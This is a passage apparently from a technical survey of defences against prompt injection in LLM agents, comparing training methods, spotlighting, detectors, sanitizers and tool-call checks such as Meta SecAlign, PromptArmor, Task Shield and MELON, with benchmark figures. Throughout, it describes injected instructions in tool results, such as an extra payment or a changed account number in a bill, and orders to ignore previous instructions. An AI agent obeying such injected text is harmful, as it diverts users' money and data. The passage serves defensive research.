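The 2026 paper extends the idea to five levels and varies the training loss with the severity of the violation. Letting a tool result override the platform's safety rules, for instance, should count for more than a violation near the bottom of the hierarchy. Five levels give ten pairs that can conflict, and according to the paper, no earlier published method had been evaluated on every pair. More levels also make the rules more useful to a company that runs agents for customers, since its policies can rank between the model developer's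 and the user's.

Commercial developers have published little of what others would need to reproduce their training. *Meta SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Google both train their models to distinguish the user's message from tool results, but that the code and data for OpenAI's defence are not available. With newer systems such as GPT-5, outsiders also can't tell how much of the resistance comes from training, because the service may run other, hidden defences.

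A developer who wants GPT-4o to treat a document as untrusted has to present it as a tool result, even if the application has no tools. Chen and colleagues found that this lowered the quality of the answers. GPT-4o's win rate on AlpacaEval2 was 62 percent when the instruction and the document were both in the user's message, and 56 percent when the document came from a dummy tool. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 69 to 45 percent.

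### Meta SecAlign and the step to agents

Researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley built Meta SecAlign, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from Llama 3 models. They kept the usual roles for the system prompt, the user and the model's replies, and added an input role for any untrusted text. A developer puts a web page or tool result in this role and leaves the rest of the application's format unchanged.

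SecAlign's original training did not carry over well to an agent. The table shows percentages for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model without a defence, with the original SecAlign training, and as Meta SecAlign. WASP is a benchmark in which an agent works through web pages. Its attack figure counts every case in which the agent started the attacker's task, even if it didn't finish.

| | Undefended | Original SecAlign | Meta SecAlign |
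|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed without attack | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
| AgentDojo, attack success rate | 14.7 | 0 | 1.9 |
| InjecAgent, attack success rate | 53.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| WASP, tasks completed without attack | 62.2 | 45.9 | 59.5 |
| WASP, agent diverted at some point | 20.2 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

The original training produced perfect security scores on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, but the agent could do almost nothing on AgentDojo, so its security score there means little. On AlpacaEval2, the same model lost less than 6 points, so a developer who had tested only written answers would have missed the problem. InjecAgent would not have shown it either, because it can't measure utility.

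Chen and colleagues solved the problem with two changes to the training data. They put the injected instruction before the data in half of the samples and after it in the other half. When every injection comes at the end, a model can learn to ignore the last sentence, which may be part of a tool result that an agent needs.

Meta SecAlign also replaced the dataset's target answers. These came from text-davinci-003, a much older model, and training on them taught Llama to write like that model whenever the input role was present. The new targets were Llama's own answers to the same prompts without an injection. Either change alone raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 6 to only 15.5 percent. Both together raised it to 77.3 percent in an earlier version of the paper, which gives a somewhat lower figure for the finished model than the current one in the table.

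Training on a larger dataset gave worse results. With 50,000 samples from Natural-Instructions, injected orders to print a fixed word succeeded in 55 percent of cases, compared with 0.5 percent when the same method used the usual 19,000 samples. Natural-Instructions has longer texts, in which a single injected instruction stands out less. Chen and colleagues suspect that these instructions were easy to ignore during training, so the model learned little about resisting more prominent ones.

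In the tests behind the table's AgentDojo and InjecAgent figures, the software repeated the user's request after each tool result, which provided some of the protection. Most of it comes from the training. Without the repetition, attacks on the undefended model succeeded in 23 percent of cases on AgentDojo and 86 percent on InjecAgent, compared with 2.3 and 2.1 percent for Meta SecAlign.

Surprisingly, Meta SecAlign completes more ordinary tasks than the undefended model it was trained from. The difference is too large to be noise, even on AgentDojo's small set of tasks. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 49 to 70 percent for the undefended model and 76 to 91 percent for Meta SecAlign. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on general instructions may have improved the model's ability as an agent. Another possible reason is that the undefended model sometimes treats harmless text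 in a tool result as a request. When Chen and colleagues asked both models to rewrite sentences that were commands, the undefended model did so correctly in 20 percent of cases and Meta SecAlign in 79 percent.

Developers can also adjust the strength of the defence after training by changing α, the LoRA scaling factor. LoRA computes each adapted weight matrix as W + (α/r)BA, where W is the original matrix, B and A are the small trained matrices and r is their rank. Setting α to zero gives the original model, and setting it between zero and its training value gives a weaker defence. In the tests, raising α steadily reduced the attack success rate and changed average utility little. A high α is therefore a sensible default, unless a developer's own tests show that it reduces performance on the tasks their system needs to do.

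### Does the training generalise to tool results?

Ji and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion when they compared agent defences. The Meta SecAlign adapter for Llama-3.1-8B did worse than other defences when attacks arrived in tool results. They attribute this to poor generalisation by fine-tuned models, one of the six root causes of defence failure they identify. The explanation is plausible because Meta SecAlign's training samples are mostly short, general requests and contain no tool calls.

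But the results for the 70-billion-parameter model show that this kind of training can generalise. The model was trained on the same type of data, with no agent tasks, and resisted nearly all the attacks on three agent benchmarks. The attacks it faced were not easier, either. Ji and colleagues based their main comparison on fixed attack templates like those in AgentDojo and InjecAgent, so both sets of results mostly concern static attacks.

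Model size could explain part of the difference, since a larger model may learn a more general rule from the same samples. However, SecAlign's original training reduced the attack success rate on InjecAgent from 76 percent to zero for Llama3-8B-Instruct, about as small as the model Ji and colleagues tested. A small model can therefore learn to ignore instructions in a tool result, at least in a benchmark with a single ready-made result per case. That test does not show whether the model could still do its work, and the 70-billion-parameter version with the original training could not.

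The format may matter as much as the size. Meta SecAlign was trained to treat text in the input role as untrusted, and Chen and colleagues stress that developers must use the exact format from its training. Agent software normally puts tool results in a separate role, so a developer who adds the adapter to an existing agent without changing this may get little protection. The published results do not show which of these factors was responsible. A fair test would run the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models in the same agent software, with tool results in the input role, and report both tasks completed and attacks resisted.

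The evidence so far indicates that training on written answers can protect an agent but does not do so reliably, which is a narrower claim than the one Ji and colleagues make. There is also little evidence about how well it works against determined attackers. Chen and colleagues themselves expected automated attacks to succeed against Meta SecAlign substantially more often than the fixed ones.

In the December bill example, the user's request would go in the user role and the contents of the file in the input role. An instruction in the file to make an extra payment would closely resemble the training samples, so the model would probably ignore it. But the training doesn't teach the model to question a false account number, because the right answer in every sample uses the data and disregards only the added instruction. This fits the results of Gong and colleagues, who found Meta SecAlign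 much easier to mislead into giving a plausible wrong answer than into doing an obviously unrelated task.

The training could also hinder the agent when a user wants it to follow instructions in a file, such as the steps of a setup guide. Meta SecAlign's policy is to act as if injected instructions were not there, and its training samples do not teach it to recognise when a user has authorised the instructions in a document. A developer could put the guide in the user role, but the model would then trust everything in it, including any line an attacker had added.

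## Marking, filtering and cleaning the text an agent reads

Developers who use a model through a commercial service usually can't retrain it, but they control the software that passes text to it. Before the agent reads outside text, that software can mark it as data, check it for injections, or remove suspicious passages. These defences don't require access to the model's weights, so they work with almost any agent.

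### Marking outside text

The simplest way to mark outside text is to put a symbol, called a delimiter, before and after it and instruct the model not to obey anything in between. StruQ also uses delimiters but trains the model to respect them, whereas this method relies only on the instruction. Another simple measure is to repeat the user's request after each tool result, so that the model reads the real task last.

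Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft developed three ways of marking text, which they present in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). The table shows what each does to one line of the December bill.

| Form of spotlighting | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | Total 98.70 |
| Delimiting | «Total 98.70» |
| Datamarking | Total^98.70 |
| Encoding | VG90YWwgOTguNzA= |

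Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, so the mark appears throughout the text, including in anything an attacker has added. Encoding rewrites the text in a standard code such as base64, which capable models can read without help. In all three forms, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply only with a particular word. They report that it reduced the attack success rate on GPT-family models from above 50 percent to below 2 percent. The effect varied with the form of spotlighting. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, about 60 percent of attacks succeeded without a defence. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and delimiters halved the rate. Datamarking reduced it to 3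 percent for summaries and 8 percent for questions about a document. Encoding reduced it to zero for summaries and 1.8 percent for questions.

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, only encoding achieved the headline figure, but it also made the model much worse at ordinary tasks. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most of the language benchmarks. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest, since datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four benchmarks.

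They advise against plain delimiters, because an attacker who learns the delimiters can imitate them. For datamarking, they suggest choosing a new random marker each time. A marker of k characters from a set of N has Nᵏ possible values, so five characters from a set of ten give 100,000 markers. An attacker is therefore unlikely to be able to reuse a leaked marker.

Hines and colleagues compare LLMs to early telephone networks, which carried control signals and voices on the same line. Engineers gave the control tones their own frequencies, which prevented accidental interference, but callers learned to imitate the tones to make free calls. Telephone companies later moved the signals to a separate channel. Spotlighting is like the separate frequencies, because the marked text still reaches the model through the same channel as its instructions.

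The 2024 tests used models from 2022 and 2023 and covered only written answers. Simple marking has worked less well in agents. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that delimiters reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 58 to 42 percent. Repeating the user's request reduced it to 28 percent, with no loss of utility. They also added data-stealing attacks to τ-bench, a benchmark of long conversations between an agent and a user. There, attacks succeeded 53 percent of the time with either measure and 56 percent of the time with no defence. They call the first measure spotlighting but used only delimiters, the form that Hines and colleagues advise against, so the results are little evidence about datamarking or encoding in an agent.

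### Detectors and the base-rate problem

A detector checks whether incoming text contains an injection. Many are small models trained on labelled examples of clean and injected text.

The main difficulty for injection detectors is that injections are rare. Suppose 1 document in 1,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95 percent of injections and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean documents. Out of 100,000 documents, it flags 95 of the 100 that contain an injection and 999 of the 99,900 that are clean. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9 percent, are real. If only 1 document in 10,000 contains an injection, fewer than 1 percent of the alarms are real. An agent that stops at every alarm would then almost always stop for no reason, and a person reviewing the alarms would probably soon start dismissing them.

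The chance of a false alarm also grows with each tool result an agent reads during a task. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier from the company Protect AI wrongly flagged 28 percent of AgentDojo's clean tool results. If its errors were independent, a task with five tool results would have an 81 percent chance of at least one false alarm. This probably explains the large loss of utility that Bhagwatkar and colleagues found with a Protect AI classifier. With it, the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed fell from 83 to 41 percent, and the model's score on τ-bench fell from 52 to 7 percent.

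### A general model as the detector

PromptArmor uses an ordinary LLM, without further training, to detect injections. The model receives each tool result and is prompted to detect any injection and identify the injected words. It can compare the text with the user's task, so it may detect an instruction that looks harmless but is unrelated to the task.

The detector can be the same model as the agent. In tests by Shi and colleagues, attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4.1 agent in 55 percent of cases, but GPT-4.1 missed only 0.13 percent of injections when used as a detector. Apparently a model can recognise an injection when asked to look for one, even if it would have followed the same text while doing another task. Earlier studies had concluded that prompting an ordinary model to detect injections doesn't work. Shi and colleagues attribute that to older models and less careful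 prompts.

Known-answer detection checks a document for injections indirectly. The software tells a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the document, which follows the instruction. If the model doesn't return the key, it has probably obeyed something in the document. In a version called DataSentinel, developers fine-tune the detector by alternating between finding injections that evade it and training it to catch them. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who knows about the defence can exploit a structural weakness in known-answer detection.

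Shi and colleagues compared these detectors on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They tried four wordings of each attack and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. The last column, calculated from the error rates, gives the share of alarms that would be real if 1 in 1,000 tool results contained an injection. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | False positives | Missed injections | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Real alarms at 1 in 1,000 |
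|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5 | 64.3 | – |
| Protect AI classifier | 28.4 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 29.7 | 0.3 |
| DataSentinel | 0.1 | 48.8 | 38.6 | 46.4 | 34 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 6.8 | 51.4 | 0.7 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 68.7 | 59 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0 | 72.0 | 15 |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.1 | 76.4 | 23 |

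GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both miss almost no injections, but GPT-4.1 raises eight times as many false alarms. Even with GPT-4o, about four alarms in ten would be false. These rates depend on AgentDojo's clean tool results, and a real mailbox may contain more text that resembles an injection.

Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) got worse results with PromptArmor. In *PromptSleuth*, they report that it wrongly flagged 3.6 percent of AgentDojo's clean inputs and missed 11.7 percent of injections. They ran most of their experiments on GPT-4.1-mini, so a weaker detector model may account for some of the difference. At these error rates, only about 2 percent of alarms would be real.

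### Comparing intentions

PromptSleuth, the detector that Wang and colleagues propose, compares what different parts of the input ask for. The reasoning is that an attacker can reword an injection endlessly but always has to introduce a task that the application isn't supposed to do. The detector works in three steps:

1. An LLM summarises the tasks in the system prompt and in the incoming text, using two to five words for each, such as "manage email" or "send API token".
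2. It labels each incoming task as related or unrelated to the tasks in the system prompt.
3. It groups the related tasks together and reports an injection if any task is left over.

On AgentDojo with GPT-5-mini, PromptSleuth wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of clean inputs and missed 3.4 percent of injections. On Wang and colleagues' own benchmark with GPT-4.1-mini, it wrongly flagged 14 percent of clean inputs because the model classified task-like text as an injection. Using GPT-5-mini reduced this false positive rate to almost zero, but each check took about 14 seconds instead of 2. Checking ten tool results in sequence would therefore take over two minutes.

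The short summaries remove an attacker's disguises, but they can also remove the difference between the user's task and the attacker's. Wang and colleagues give the example of "book the cheapest hotel" and "book the most expensive hotel", whose summaries are nearly the same. A second payment in the December bill could cause the same problem, since both payments might be summarised as "send money". PromptSleuth also relies on a system prompt that clearly defines the application's purpose, so it has much less to compare against in a general assistant.

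### Cleaning tool results

A detector that blocks a whole document also blocks the information the agent needs, so an attacker could stop an agent from paying a bill by adding a suspicious line to it. PromptArmor removes the injected passage and passes on the rest, which is why agents with PromptArmor and a recent model completed more tasks under attack than undefended ones. PromptArmor's detector model may not copy the passage exactly, so its software searches for the same words in the same order and allows other characters between them.

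Some methods avoid deciding whether an instruction is malicious. *CommandSans* cleans tool results token by token, on the principle that data should not contain executable instructions. *CausalArmor* (2026) estimates how parts of the input affect the model and cleans only the dominant passage.

A stricter method is to pass on only the fields that the task needs. For the bill, these would be the payee's account number, the amount and the due date. Ordinary code can check that the amount is a number, so that field can't contain an instruction. However, the developer has to define the fields for each kind of task, which is difficult if the agent gets a new kind of request every day. Free-text fields, such as the body of an email, could still carry an injection.

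### Two firewalls at the tool boundary

In October 2025, Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simpler design that needs no task-specific rules. They placed one LLM before the agent's tools and another after them, and called both models firewalls. The first, the Minimizer, receives the user's task, a description of the tool and the call's arguments, and removes any information the tool doesn't need before the call runs. The second, the Sanitizer, receives the user's task and the tool's result, and rewrites the result before the agent sees it to remove any injection that would make the agent do something unrelated to the task.

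The table shows their results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, in percent.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 50.0 | 57.7 |
| Minimizer | 70.0 | 50.0 | 18.2 |
| Sanitizer | 74.1 | 69.2 | 0 |
| Both | 58.4 | 58.6 | 0 |

The Minimizer mostly helped against attempts to steal information. In AgentDojo's banking attack, it might remove the name of the user's music service from the payment, but the payment could still go through. It also removed information that legitimate calls needed, so the Sanitizer did better alone than with the Minimizer.

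The size of the utility loss is unclear. The paper's main results give 74 percent of tasks completed with the Sanitizer and no attack, but its breakdown by environment gives 68 percent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks that the agent completed less reliably with the Sanitizer, and they attribute seven of these to mistakes by the agent. But random mistakes should produce gains on other tasks as well as losses, and the average fell, so the Sanitizer may have made some results harder to use even when it kept the necessary information. Rewriting every result also takes more computing, and the defended system generated 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended one.

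On τ-bench, the Sanitizer reduced the attack success rate from 56 percent to zero, and the agent completed more tasks than before. The rate fell from 8.3 to 0.3 percent on InjecAgent and from about 68 to 16 percent on Agent Security Bench. Bhagwatkar and colleagues nevertheless claim "perfect security" on all four benchmarks. Agent Security Bench counts some harmless tool calls as attacks, which is a good reason to distrust the 16 percent but does not show that the true rate is zero. In their abstract for the NeurIPS conference, they claim more cautiously that the attack success rate on each benchmark was either zero or the lowest.

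### Near-perfect scores and weak benchmarks

The Sanitizer is one short prompt, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not adjust for any model or benchmark. They argue that if something this simple stops nearly every attack, the attacks must be too easy to recognise. Many of them use fixed phrases and conspicuous tags. InjecAgent's "enhanced" attacks add an emphatic order to ignore all previous instructions. They succeeded less often than the basic version against an undefended GPT-4o (3.8 percent of cases versus 8.3 percent), probably because developers have trained recent models to ignore such orders.

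Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found errors in how the benchmarks score agents. In the original version of AgentDojo's December bill task, the attacker's text replaced the amount and the account number, so the agent could not pay the bill even if it ignored the attack. The benchmark still counted this as a failure. One Slack task required a colleague to receive exactly one new message, so the agent failed if it sent the right message and then another. After they corrected such errors, the share of tasks that an undefended GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 61 to 72 percent.

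Agent Security Bench had a larger problem, because its software added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them. When the agent could choose freely, the attack success rate fell from about 70 to 9 percent. The benchmark's utility measure was also easy to satisfy, and Llama 3.3 70B got a perfect score by calling every available tool at every step. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop evaluating defences on InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench and instead use their corrected version of AgentDojo with stronger attacks.

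Their own stronger attacks support this argument. In AgentDojo's Slack environment, the standard attacks never succeeded against the Sanitizer and succeeded in 8 percent of cases against PromptArmor. Where those attacks failed, Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried stronger ones, some designed with knowledge of the defence, and the total success rate rose to 30 percent against the Sanitizer and about 76 percent against PromptArmor. The standard attacks' failure against the Sanitizer is therefore better evidence that they are weak than that the Sanitizer is secure. Shi and colleagues had reported that PromptArmor withstood adaptive attacks, so the result depends heavily on who designs the test.

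### False data and legitimate instructions

Marking, detection and cleaning all target injected instructions, so they can miss false data. If someone changes only the account number on the December bill, the file contains no new instruction. Datamarking would correctly label the number as data, and the agent would still use it. PromptArmor would find no injected passage, and PromptSleuth would detect only a task that matches the user's request. Software that passed on only the necessary fields would still include the false number.

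The genuine bill in AgentDojo contains an instruction to pay by bank transfer to the account shown. A cleaner that removed every instruction might delete the account number too. The Sanitizer should leave the sentence alone because it is related to the user's task, but it would be just as related if the account belonged to an attacker.

Strict defences can also block instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. When a user asks an agent to follow a setup guide, a strict cleaner would remove the steps, and a model that follows the rules of spotlighting would not carry them out. A more lenient filter has to judge which instructions belong to the task, often with little context. In one InjecAgent case, the user asks for the latest email about a project, and the tool result contains a request to give an emergency vehicle priority at certain intersections. The Sanitizer let some requests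 of this kind through because, without more context, they could be ordinary parts of the message.

Hines and colleagues also describe "accidental" injections, in which an agent acts on an instruction that an honest author wrote for a human reader. Marking can help in these cases because nobody is trying to imitate the marks. Mistakes that start with the agent still require a check on its actions, such as the one LlamaFirewall performs.

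## Checking each tool call against the user's request

Some defences let the agent read outside text unchanged, then check whether the user's request explains each tool call before the software executes it. They can therefore stop an attack whose wording no filter recognised. Task Shield and LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck use a language model to judge the call. MELON, AttriGuard and AgentSentry run the agent again with part of its input changed to see whether it makes the same call.

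### Task Shield

An injected instruction can be harmless in itself. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, give the example of a menu with a hidden request to list the costs of every dish, when the user asked about only one. They therefore test whether an instruction serves the user's goals instead of whether it is harmful. Task Shield does this in four steps:

1. An LLM extracts the tasks from the user's message and puts them in a list. It rewrites questions as tasks, so "Where is the dinner?" would become "Find the location of the dinner".
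2. The LLM extracts everything that could be an instruction from each tool result and from the agent's own replies.
3. It scores each instruction and each proposed tool call against every task in the list.
4. If something scores zero for all the tasks, the software sends corrective feedback to the agent.

Each score is between 0 and 1. A step that the task requires gets 1, and a reasonable intermediate step gets a lower score. For example, if the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free gets a high score even though it books nothing. The total for instruction i is Cᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ, where cᵢⱼ is its score for task j. Task Shield flags the instruction only if Cᵢ is 0.

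The LLM must also give a tool call a score of 0 if its arguments don't fit the task. Jia and colleagues give the example of an agent that is about to email Bob when the user asked it to email Alice. There is no attacker in this example, so the check can also catch ordinary mistakes.

The software blocks a flagged call and sends the agent a message that identifies the problem, warns of the risk and repeats the user's tasks. The agent then tries again, and this can go on for several rounds. A flagged tool result still reaches the agent, but with the warning attached.

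Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, using the same model as agent and checker. With GPT-4o, it reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 48 to 2 percent. The agent completed 70 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 50 percent without the defence. When there was no attack, it completed 73 percent with the defence and 69 percent without it, but this is a difference of only four tasks in a single run. The attack success rate fell from 27 to 2 percent with GPT-4o-mini and from 8 to 1 percent with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the defence did not reduce the number of tasks either model completed when there was no attack.

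Task Shield also raises many false alarms. Ji and colleagues found them in 45 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. The rate was 75 percent for workspace tasks, 45 percent for travel, 19 percent for Slack and 13 percent for banking. Yet the agent completed 84 percent of tasks with Task Shield and 80 percent without it.

Ji and colleagues attribute this to the feedback. If a defence stops the agent at every alarm, a false alarm usually means a failed task. With Task Shield, the agent can try again after a false alarm, either by justifying the call better or by finding another way to do the task. An attacker's call should score zero again on the second attempt, although each new round adds another chance of a checking error. The checks also use a lot of compute, because every tool call and every tool result triggers further calls to a model.

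In the December bill example, Task Shield's list would contain one task, paying the bill. An extra payment that reveals the user's music service does not help with that task, so Task Shield should flag the instruction when the agent reads the file, and flag the transfer if the agent still proposes it.

Task Shield is much less likely to detect a changed account number in a file, because the payment still serves the user's task and the number in the tool call matches the one in the file. The checker's prompt includes a warning that information from tools may be untrustworthy, but the user didn't name an account for the checker to compare the number with.

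### AlignmentCheck

AlignmentCheck is the part of LlamaFirewall, Meta's set of guardrails, that looks for signs of prompt injection in an agent's behaviour. It prompts an LLM to reason step by step about whether the agent's actions fit the user's request.

Ji and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck with GPT-4o as the agent. On AgentDojo, it reduced the average attack success rate from 16 to 2 percent, while the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 80 to 77 percent. On Agent Security Bench, which also counts some harmless calls as attacks, the attack success rate fell only from 31 to 14 percent. AlignmentCheck increased the number of tokens per AgentDojo task from about 8,000 to 16,400 and the time from 5 to 14 seconds.

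In the bill example, AlignmentCheck should object to a second payment but accept a changed account number, much as Task Shield does.

### MELON

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2025) is based on the observation that a hijacked agent's next call depends very little on the user's request. If the agent would make the same call without that request, the data it read probably caused the call.

MELON runs the agent twice at each step. The original run has the normal context. In the masked run, the software replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt, leaves out the agent's earlier actions, and joins all the tool results so far into one text. The neutral prompt tells the model to summarise this text and follow any instructions in it. If the text is harmless, the model should write a summary and call no tools. If the text contains an injection, the model should make the attacker's call. The software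 records this call and compares it with the calls in the original run.

MELON raises an alarm if

sim(c, h) > 0.8

for any new call c in the original run and any call h that the masked run has produced so far. An embedding model turns each call into a list of numbers, and sim is the cosine similarity of two such lists. Earlier calls from the masked run count because the masked agent has no user task to do and may start on the attacker's task sooner. For some tools, MELON compares only the arguments that matter most, such as the recipient and amount of a payment.

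The comparison covers only tool calls because the two runs can make the same call but describe it differently. When Zhu and colleagues compared the agent's complete replies instead, the success rate of the strongest attack rose from 1 to 17 percent. They also chose not to raise an alarm whenever the masked run calls a tool, because many injections fail to influence the real agent, and stopping it then would only prevent it from finishing the user's task.

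With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 16 to 0.2 percent. With o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, the rate was about 1 percent. But MELON stops the agent at every alarm, and GPT-4o completed 68 percent of tasks without an attack, compared with 80 percent without the defence. Repeating the user's request after each tool result raised MELON's completion rate to 76 percent, with an attack success rate of 0.3 percent. Zhu and colleagues estimate that MELON doubles the cost of running an agent, while Ji and colleagues found that it used nearly seven times as many tokens.

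Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that got past MELON. In 48 of them, the attacker needed only a written answer, such as a recommendation to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare. In ten others, the agent used information it already had in the original run but fetched it again in the masked run, so the calls didn't match.

In the December bill example, MELON would detect the extra payment because both runs would propose it. It would then stop the agent, possibly before the agent had paid the real bill.

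MELON also stops the agent when nobody has tampered with the bill. The masked run reads the genuine bill and proposes the same bank transfer as the original run, so MELON treats it as an attack. With GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on about 9 percent of harmless tasks, and Zhu and colleagues found that all of them came from tasks where the user asked the agent to act on instructions in outside material. They argue that these tasks are real security risks because the agent carries out unverified instructions. That is a fair point about a to-do list on a public website, but when the bill is genuine, MELON blocks a payment the user asked for.

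MELON would stop a payment to a changed account number for the same reason, so the user can't tell from its alarm whether the account is genuine. If the bill gave only an amount and an account number, without asking for payment, the masked run would probably just summarise it, and MELON would then allow the payment regardless of who owned the account.

### The proof behind MELON

Zhu and colleagues call MELON "provable". Their proof concerns an extended version with n different neutral prompts, which averages the n similarity scores and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold θ. Let μ_B be the expected similarity when the agent's action is benign, and μ_V the expected similarity when an injection has caused it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent random quantities, then gives

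P(false alarm) ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ_B)²)

P(missed attack) ≤ exp(−2n(μ_V − θ)²)

as long as μ_B < θ < μ_V. In the paper's example, μ_B is 0.3, μ_V is 0.7, θ is 0.5 and n is 100. Both limits are then exp(−8), or about 0.03 percent. (The paper gives 0.018 percent, which seems to be a miscalculation.) With a single neutral prompt, the same formula gives a limit of 92 percent, which is almost no guarantee. The main tests used only one neutral prompt, so the low attack success rates are experimental results that the proof doesn't explain.

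The proof also assumes that the n scores are independent, which is doubtful because all the masked runs use the same model and read the same text. When Zhu and colleagues tried four other neutral prompts, one at a time, the agent completed 67 to 70 percent of harmless tasks with each. This suggests that different prompts mostly cause the same false alarms.

The other assumption is that the expected similarity is on the correct side of the threshold. This may be true on average, but a user needs it to be true for the document the agent is reading. It probably isn't true for the genuine December bill, because any neutral prompt that tells the model to follow instructions is likely to produce the payment. More prompts would then make a false alarm more certain. They would also make a missed attack more certain if an attacker found a text that influenced the agent but not the masked runs.

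### Which input caused the call

MELON tests whether the data alone would produce the call, while AttriGuard, a method from 2026, tests whether the agent would still make the call if the data had less power to give commands. According to *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), AttriGuard takes each proposed call separately and runs the agent again with the outside text weakened. If the agent makes the same call, the user's request and the remaining information can account for it. A call to pay a genuine bill should pass this test, because the user's request to pay it is still there.

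AgentSentry, a method proposed by Zhang and colleagues, varies both the request and the data. After each tool result, it saves the agent's state and determines what the agent would do in up to four situations, without executing anything.

| | Original tool result | Cleaned tool result |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | The call the agent is about to make | Does it still make this call? |
| Neutral probe | The call that the text tries to cause | Does the text still cause this call? |

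The neutral probe is a prompt that has the model check whether the text contains an attempt to control the agent. If it does, the model quotes the relevant words and states the tool call they would lead to. Ordinary code then removes those words to produce the cleaned tool result.

AgentSentry's main test compares the two columns of the table. Let a be the call the agent is about to make and m the call that the probe found. The software calculates

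S_L = p(a | request, original) − p(a | request, cleaned)

S_M = p(m | probe, original) − p(m | probe, cleaned)

where p is the share of runs that produce exactly that call, with the same tool and the same arguments. It raises an alarm if both differences are positive, which means that removing the suspicious words makes both calls disappear. In the tests, each situation needed only one run, so p was always 0 or 1. Two further rules deal with slower attacks. One looks for a trend over three successive tool results, and the other checks whether the agent is about to make a call that an earlier probe traced to injected words.

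After an alarm, the agent continues with the cleaned text. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of continuing by running Qwen3-Max on AgentDojo's workspace tasks. Under attack, it completed 92 percent of tasks when it could continue and 55 percent when the same alarms stopped it. No attacks succeeded in either case. This supports Jia and colleagues' decision to correct the agent instead of stopping it.

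The table below gives the main results, in percent, from Zhang and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo. The figures for runs under attack are averages over three kinds of attack.

| Model | Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 26.2 | 50.4 | 78.4 | – |
| GPT-4o | AttriGuard | 4.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 25.8 |
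| GPT-4o | AgentSentry | 0 | 74.1 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | None | 38.9 | 40.2 | 72.2 | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AttriGuard | 1.5 | 67.7 | 71.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AgentSentry | 0 | 71.7 | 75.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | None | 33.2 | 57.7 | 85.6 | – |
| Qwen3-Max | AttriGuard | 7.3 | 74.9 | 76.3 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | AgentSentry | 0 | 82.5 | 80.4 | 4.1 |

AgentSentry stopped all 949 attacks on each model, though the 95 percent confidence interval for the attack success rate extends up to 0.39 percent. The reported percentages suggest that each environment faced only one kind of attack. The banking tasks apparently faced the kind that succeeded least often against an undefended GPT-4o, so these results are weaker evidence about payments than they seem.

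The comparison with AttriGuard comes from the developers of a competing method. In the same tests, when there was no attack, Task Shield reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed from 78 to 71 percent, whereas Jia and colleagues and Ji and colleagues found no loss. Zhang and colleagues describe Task Shield as blocking steps that don't fit the user's goal, so their version may have made less use of feedback. Without a defence, GPT-3.5-Turbo also completed twice as many tasks in their tests as in Jia and colleagues' tests. Such differences make it risky to compare scores from different papers.

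Zhang and colleagues also built a set of 96 longer tasks, in which the injected text takes effect only after several more steps. Eleven of the 96 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry and 71 against AttriGuard. In half of the tasks, the agent was supposed to send a message and the attacker tried to get it to include information from outside the task, so the tool and the recipient were both correct. AgentSentry's trend rule reduced the number of successful attacks on these 48 tasks from 43 to 7.

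With Qwen3-Max, AgentSentry increased the average time for a harmless task from 17 to 38 seconds and used 2.5 times as many tokens. For tasks under attack, the time rose from 26 to 50 seconds with AgentSentry and to 53 seconds with AttriGuard.

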